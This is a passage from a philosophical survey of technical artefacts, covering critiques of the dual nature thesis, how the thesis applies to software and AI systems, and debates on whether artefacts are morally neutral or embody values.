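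Of the other two critics, Davis Baird proposed that a device's function is simply a reliable link between inputs and outputs. Kroes and Meijers answer that every physical system has countless such links and that nothing could malfunction under this definition. Daniel Rothbart wanted to extend the dual nature to chemical samples in experiments. Kroes and Meijers accept this only for substances that people have modified or designed. A catalyst that disintegrates too quickly malfunctions, but a natural sample that behaves unexpectedly does not.

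Krist Vaesen of Eindhoven objected that the programme had reduced people's intentions to functions. Vaesen (2011), in *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, describes a British shop scale that its manufacturer redesigned in the 1980s to make it cheaper to produce. The new model did the same job with four main components instead of eight, and workers could add them all from above. Similarly, American manufacturers adopted William Sellers's screw, with a thread angle of 60 degrees, over Joseph Whitworth's, with 55, because it was much easier to make, though no better at holding things together.

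Vaesen also discusses the Tricho System, a 1920s machine that removed unwanted hair with X-rays. It performed its function, but it also gave its clients skin cancer. Defining its function as *safe* hair removal would imply that every description of a function needs an endless list of things the artefact must not do, such as electrocuting its user.

Vaesen presents this as an addition to the dual nature thesis, though Kroes and Meijers had partly conceded it in 2002 when they counted beauty and cultural meaning as intentional properties. His cases show that an artefact's function often doesn't explain its structure. He also believes he has refuted Kroes's 2006 statement that a complete description of an artefact "involves" both functional and structural features, but strictly speaking he has not, because a description can involve both and other features too.

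Vaccari makes the opposite complaint, that the programme neglects matter. In Houkes and Vermaas's theory, an artefact's physical capacities appear only as objects of justified belief, so matter does little more than limit what people may believe. Yet technology often develops in ways nobody planned. Text messaging, for example, began as a side feature of mobile phones.

Vermaas had already offered a version of the theory in 2009 that requires the artefact to actually have the capacity. Vaccari objects that even here designers choose an artefact because they *believe* it has the capacity. This objection seems too quick, since whether the artefact has the capacity is a fact about the artefact. It is even weaker against Kroes, because in his engine example the steam and the atmosphere move the rods whatever anyone believes. His rule of action even fits text messaging, because people can first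 discover that *X* causes *Y* and only then start using *X* to bring about *Y*. But Vaccari also asks why technologies develop along the paths they do, which the dual nature thesis does not explain.

Another criticism, which Vaesen traces to Pablo Schyfter, is that the programme pays too little attention to the social side of functions. In *Dual-nature and collectivist frameworks for technical artefacts*, Houkes, Kroes and colleagues (2011) responded to collectivist accounts with what they call a "constructive comparison". The two approaches clearly share some ground, because Houkes and Vermaas already require designers to communicate their plans to others. Kroes's rule of action is harder to reconcile with a collectivist view, since it would give a function even to a device that a lone inventor builds and uses in secret.

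### Software and AI systems

In 2002 Kroes and Meijers already regarded computer programs as a mixed case, sharing some features with technical artefacts and some with social ones. Technical artefacts always seem to be "kickable", whereas social ones, such as a code of law, are not. Programs need hardware to run on, but the same program can run on very different machines.

Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, applies the distinction between structure and function to AI systems that learn from data. Their structure consists of the training data, the engine that learns from them, the resulting model and the procedures that developers follow. Their function consists of tasks, such as classification, and the goals these serve, such as approving mortgages. Ratti concedes in a footnote that Kroes stresses the material nature of structure, while many of these components are virtual. The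 departure from Kroes is larger than Ratti acknowledges there, because Kroes's structural descriptions leave out purposes, while the term "training data" describes the data by their purpose. The flywheel argument carries over more easily, because a bank and an advertiser could use the same model for different ends, and nothing in the model determines which end it serves.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) draws on related work by Carrara and Vermaas to examine what makes an AI system the same system under the European AI Act. On their account, two artefacts made of different materials can count as the same if they share a function, an operating principle and a configuration. The social setting also matters, so systems that perform the same task may differ if people judge them by different standards. This approach suits software better than the older view that two artefacts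 are identical only if they have the same parts.

Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Dual Nature*, tested whether people understand an artefact better when somebody explains both of its sides. They call these sides architecture and relevance, and relevance is broader than Kroes's function because it includes values and social significance. Five trained student assistants explained the board game *Quarto!* to students who did not know it and who took the assistants for ordinary participants. The game itself was not in the room. Each student heard one of three kinds of explanation:

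| Explanation | Students | Explainer's talk on architecture | Explainer's talk on relevance | Mean length of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 36 | 71.7% | 5.9% | 266 seconds |
| Relevance | 35 | 26.0% | 57.1% | 514 seconds |
| Integrated | 33 | 44.4% | 38.7% | 455 seconds |

Afterwards, the 104 students answered questions about the game and chose moves in pictured game situations. Those who had heard the integrated explanation chose better moves than the other two groups combined (*p* = 0.030), but they knew no more about the game (*p* = 0.349). The evidence for better moves is weak. Only six questions tested moves, and they did not measure one ability consistently. The difference was no longer significant when Terfloth and colleagues compared the three groups separately (*p* = 0.087), or when they included two students excluded for inattention (*p* = 0.111). Length alone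 probably does not explain the result, since the relevance explanations were the longest and worked no better than the short ones on architecture. Terfloth and colleagues also draw lessons for AI systems that explain their decisions, but a game that takes about seven minutes to explain is much simpler than such a system.

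## Whether technical artefacts are morally neutral

Kroes ends his 2015 lecture by discussing the moral status of technical artefacts. An artefact can be good in the sense of working well, and people can use it for good or bad purposes. Kroes asks whether the artefact itself can also be morally good or bad, and tells his audience of engineers that the answer has far-reaching implications for designers and makers. He argues against the value neutrality thesis, the claim that only the use of artefacts can be good or bad, which he illustrates with the American gun lobby's slogan, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people".

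His argument against the thesis runs as follows:

1. The function of a technical artefact is one of its defining properties.
2. That function relates to human ends.
3. Those ends are morally significant.
4. A technical artefact, considered in itself, therefore has moral significance.

In his 2012 book, Kroes draws the same conclusion from the dual nature thesis and calls this moral significance "inherent". Here "inherent" means that the significance belongs to the object as the kind of thing it is, whatever a particular user does with it. The significance still depends on people, because functions do.

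Step 1 relies on Kroes's view that design determines what kind of thing an artefact is. Philosophers who tie functions to use plans, such as Houkes and Vermaas, could reply that the moral significance lies in the plan's goal and changes when the plan changes. Step 2 is the least controversial, because a function is by definition a means to an end.

Step 3 is harder to assess. If "morally significant" only means open to moral judgement, the step is plausible even for a paper clip, because one can always ask whether an end is worth pursuing. If it means that the end carries real moral weight, the step is false for paper clips. An artefact also serves ends at several levels. The immediate end of a gun is to fire a bullet where the user points it, and little follows from that about right and wrong. Its further ends, such as hunting, self-defence or murder, matter a great deal morally, but they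 vary with the user.

If design settles what an artefact is, its moral significance depends on its designers' ends. An army rifle's significance then comes from what its designers made it for, even if its present owner only hangs it above the fireplace. That significance stays the same when the rifle changes owners. But designers can have several ends at once, and the argument contains no rule for choosing among them.

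Step 4 transfers significance from ends to objects. In traditional ethics this is a category mistake, because only agents and their acts are open to moral assessment. Kroes and Verbeek (2014) point out in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* that the same objection counts against calling artefacts neutral, since "neutral" is a moral assessment too. The objection also does not defeat Kroes's conclusion, which is only that artefacts matter to moral judgement, not that any of them are good or bad. The gun slogan is true as a claim about who is responsible for a killing, but it does not follow that what gunmakers design guns to do is morally irrelevant.

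### Pitt's defence of neutrality

In the twelve chapters of the 2014 volume, philosophers disagree about whether artefacts are morally neutral. Pitt, Kroes's ally in the empirical turn, defends neutrality. Pitt defines a value as a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. Artefacts have no motives, so on this definition they cannot have values. Pitt recognises that this comes close to settling the question by definition, and offers two further arguments.

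Pitt's first argument is that nobody can find the values in the object. Langdon Winner argued that the city builder Robert Moses made the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses to keep poor and black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt's objection does not depend on whether it is true. He asks where in the blueprints one would see Moses's values. The height of a bridge is only one of many numbers there, and the finished road contains only stone and pavement.

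Pitt's argument would also count against functions, since nobody can point to a function in a blueprint either. The flywheel case showed that the structure of a steam engine does not determine what the engine is for, yet Pitt presumably does not doubt that engines have functions. If an artefact can have a function through its relation to people, its values need not be visible in the material.

Pitt's second, stronger argument is that even if values did end up in a product, there would be so many that singling out one would be arbitrary. Engineers, managers and marketers make decisions at every stage of a product's development, and every decision involves values. Different people also see different values in the same object. A university's president may value a football stadium for the prestige it brings, while a player may see it as the start of a professional career. A defender of embodied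 values therefore needs a principled way to say which values belong to the artefact.

### Agency and moral factors

Verbeek thinks that the neutrality thesis leaves out how technologies shape moral decisions. His main example is obstetric ultrasound. A scan presents the fetus in terms of medical variables, such as the thickness of the fold in its neck, and so makes it a possible patient. Where abortion is available, expecting a child comes to involve choosing whether to have it, and declining the scan is also a choice. According to Verbeek, nobody intended this change. He concludes that moral agency arises only from people and things together.

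Illies and Meijers, also contributors to the volume, object that we do not imprison a murderer's pistol along with him. Verbeek replies that a thing can have a part in moral agency without being an agent or deserving blame. This meets the objection but makes his claim less radical than it sounds, because people remain responsible.

Martin Peterson, whom Verbeek discusses, objects that a mountain also influences climbers' decisions, and nobody would credit it with intentions. In his view, artefacts differ from mountains only because they have a history of human intentions. Verbeek answers that the effects of ultrasound went beyond anything its designers intended. That is a good reply to the claim that only intended effects matter morally, but a mountain's effects are unintended too, so Peterson's comparison applies again. Kroes can distinguish artefacts from mountains more easily, because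 an ultrasound scanner has a function and a mountain does not.

Much of the disagreement is about what "agency" means. Johnson and Noorman distinguish three senses. An artefact can be an agent because it has effects, because it performs a task on somebody's behalf, or because it is autonomous in the way that makes people responsible for what they do. Johnson and Noorman accept the first two. A landmine, for example, kills or maims on behalf of whoever laid it. But a clock whose hands run backwards is broken rather than irresponsible, because people who delegate a task to a machine do not delegate responsibility along with it, as they do when they hire a literary agent.

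Johnson and Noorman also make it harder to consider an artefact "in itself", as Kroes does in step 4. A refrigerator keeps food cold only if its owner pays the electricity bill and the power company's staff come to work. When we call the box in the kitchen "the refrigerator", we pick out one part of a much larger system. Kroes can accept this, since he already holds that functions depend on people, but it makes the moral significance of a single object harder to separate from that of the whole system.

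In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) proposes that we stop using the word "agent" for artefacts. A moral agent can reason about right and wrong, is expected by others to behave morally, and is responsible for their actions. If speed bumps were agents too, the concept would no longer mark an important difference, namely that we can argue with people but can only rebuild or remove a speed bump. Brey instead uses the term "moral factor" for anything that helps bring about a moral outcome or influences how people behave morally. Speed bumps and potholes both slow cars down, but a speed bump is an intentional moral factor and a pothole is an accidental one.

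This vocabulary suits Kroes's position well, although Brey denies that morality can reside in an artefact independently of its surroundings. Kroes ascribes no agency to artefacts in the lecture or in his chapter of the volume. In their introduction, he and Verbeek call the idea of moral agency in artefacts radical, and they present embodied values as an alternative that at first sight seems less revolutionary because it does not involve agency. They also ask how far information technology could be used to build artificial moral agents, but leave the answer to their contributors. Brey answers that some intelligent systems may become "quasi-moral agents", able to make moral decisions but without free will or the capacity to feel blame.

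### How an artefact can embody a value

In the chapter *Can technology embody values?*, Kroes and Van de Poel (2014) ask whether value sensitive design, in which engineers try to build moral values into a technology, is possible. It is possible only if artefacts can embody moral values.

They first work out which values are at issue. Some things have value for their own sake (final value) and others only as a means (instrumental value). Defenders of neutrality admit that artefacts are useful, so the dispute must be about final value. They also distinguish intrinsic value, which depends only on an object's own properties, from extrinsic value, which depends on its relations to other things. An artefact is unlikely to have intrinsic moral value, because without its relations to people it is merely a physical object. That leaves extrinsic final value, such as the value of a mother's wedding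 ring, which her child treasures for its own sake, but only because it was hers.

The value must also come from the design. The guillotine that killed Louis XVI may have historical value for its own sake, but its makers did not design that into it. Kroes and Van de Poel therefore set two conditions for saying that an artefact *x* embodies a value *G*:

- In the right circumstances, the features that the designers gave *x* enable it to bring about *G*, or at least to help.
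- *x* has this ability because the designers designed it for *G*.

They regard the two conditions together as sufficient for embodying a value and leave open whether they are also necessary. Their examples show how the conditions work:

| Artefact | Value | Designed for it? | Able to achieve it? | Embodied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea dike | Safety from flooding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speed bump | Traffic safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
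| Overpasses, in Winner's version | Racism (a negative value) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hygrometer in a museum | Protection of paintings | No | Yes | No |
| Badly designed pacemaker | Saving lives | Yes | No | No |

They can therefore answer Pitt's second argument. Many people with many motives may work on a dike, but legal norms and design requirements specify how safe it must be, so singling out safety from among their values is not arbitrary. For the overpasses, the value need not be part of the function. A bridge carries one road over another whatever its height, and keeping buses out is a side effect, though in Winner's version it was intended.

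Kroes and Van de Poel then distinguish three kinds of value. The intended value is what designers aim for, the embodied value is what they succeed in designing into the artefact, and the realised value is what results from actual use. A speed bump put on a racetrack to test drivers' skill still embodies traffic safety but does not realise it. To find out which value an artefact embodies, one can look at what happens when people use it properly. This test is not conclusive, because proper use can have different results in different places. Designers could also pass it too easily by prescribing a way of using the product that nobody will follow. Kroes and Van de Poel therefore expect designers to anticipate how people will really use a product and to monitor the results.

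The chapter is more cautious than the lecture. The lecture's argument implies that every technical artefact has moral significance. In the chapter, an ordinary knife embodies no final value, because its function is to cut, even if cutting bread helps to keep somebody healthy. The two positions are compatible if moral significance means only relevance to moral judgement, but such relevance is not enough to make an artefact good or bad. To be good or bad, an artefact must meet something like the two conditions. A weapon optimised for killing people meets them for killing, while a pistol designed for target shooting does not, although it can kill just as well.

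Peterson's side can fall back on a weak neutrality thesis, which holds that artefacts can affect how we should judge people's actions but are never moral agents and have at most instrumental value. The examples of Kroes and Van de Poel do not clearly refute it. People surely value their safety for its own sake, and the dike seems valuable as a means to it. If engineers built a better barrier further out to sea, few people would want to keep the old dike for its own sake, whereas the owner of the wedding ring would not accept a better ring in exchange. Kroes and Van de Poel anticipate this objection and argue that a dike's function can hardly be distinguished from the value of safety, but that shows only how close the means is to the end. Peterson's side would still concede much of what Kroes wants, since the weak thesis allows that an artefact can make a moral difference.

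The condition about design raises a different problem. Suppose Moses chose low bridges only to save money. Buses would still be unable to reach the beach, but the account would no longer give a reason to say that the bridges embody racism. The account also doesn't cover the effects of ultrasound on decisions about abortion, if Verbeek is right that nobody intended them. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, agrees that artefacts can embody values through their designed properties, but finds several shortcomings in accounts of this kind and turns to affordances, the possibilities for action that an artefact offers. This approach has an advantage in the ultrasound case, because a scan gives parents a choice whatever its designers intended.

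AI systems that keep learning after release raise a further problem for the account. New data can change the behaviour their designers built in, so a system may embody a value at first and later lose it without being redesigned.
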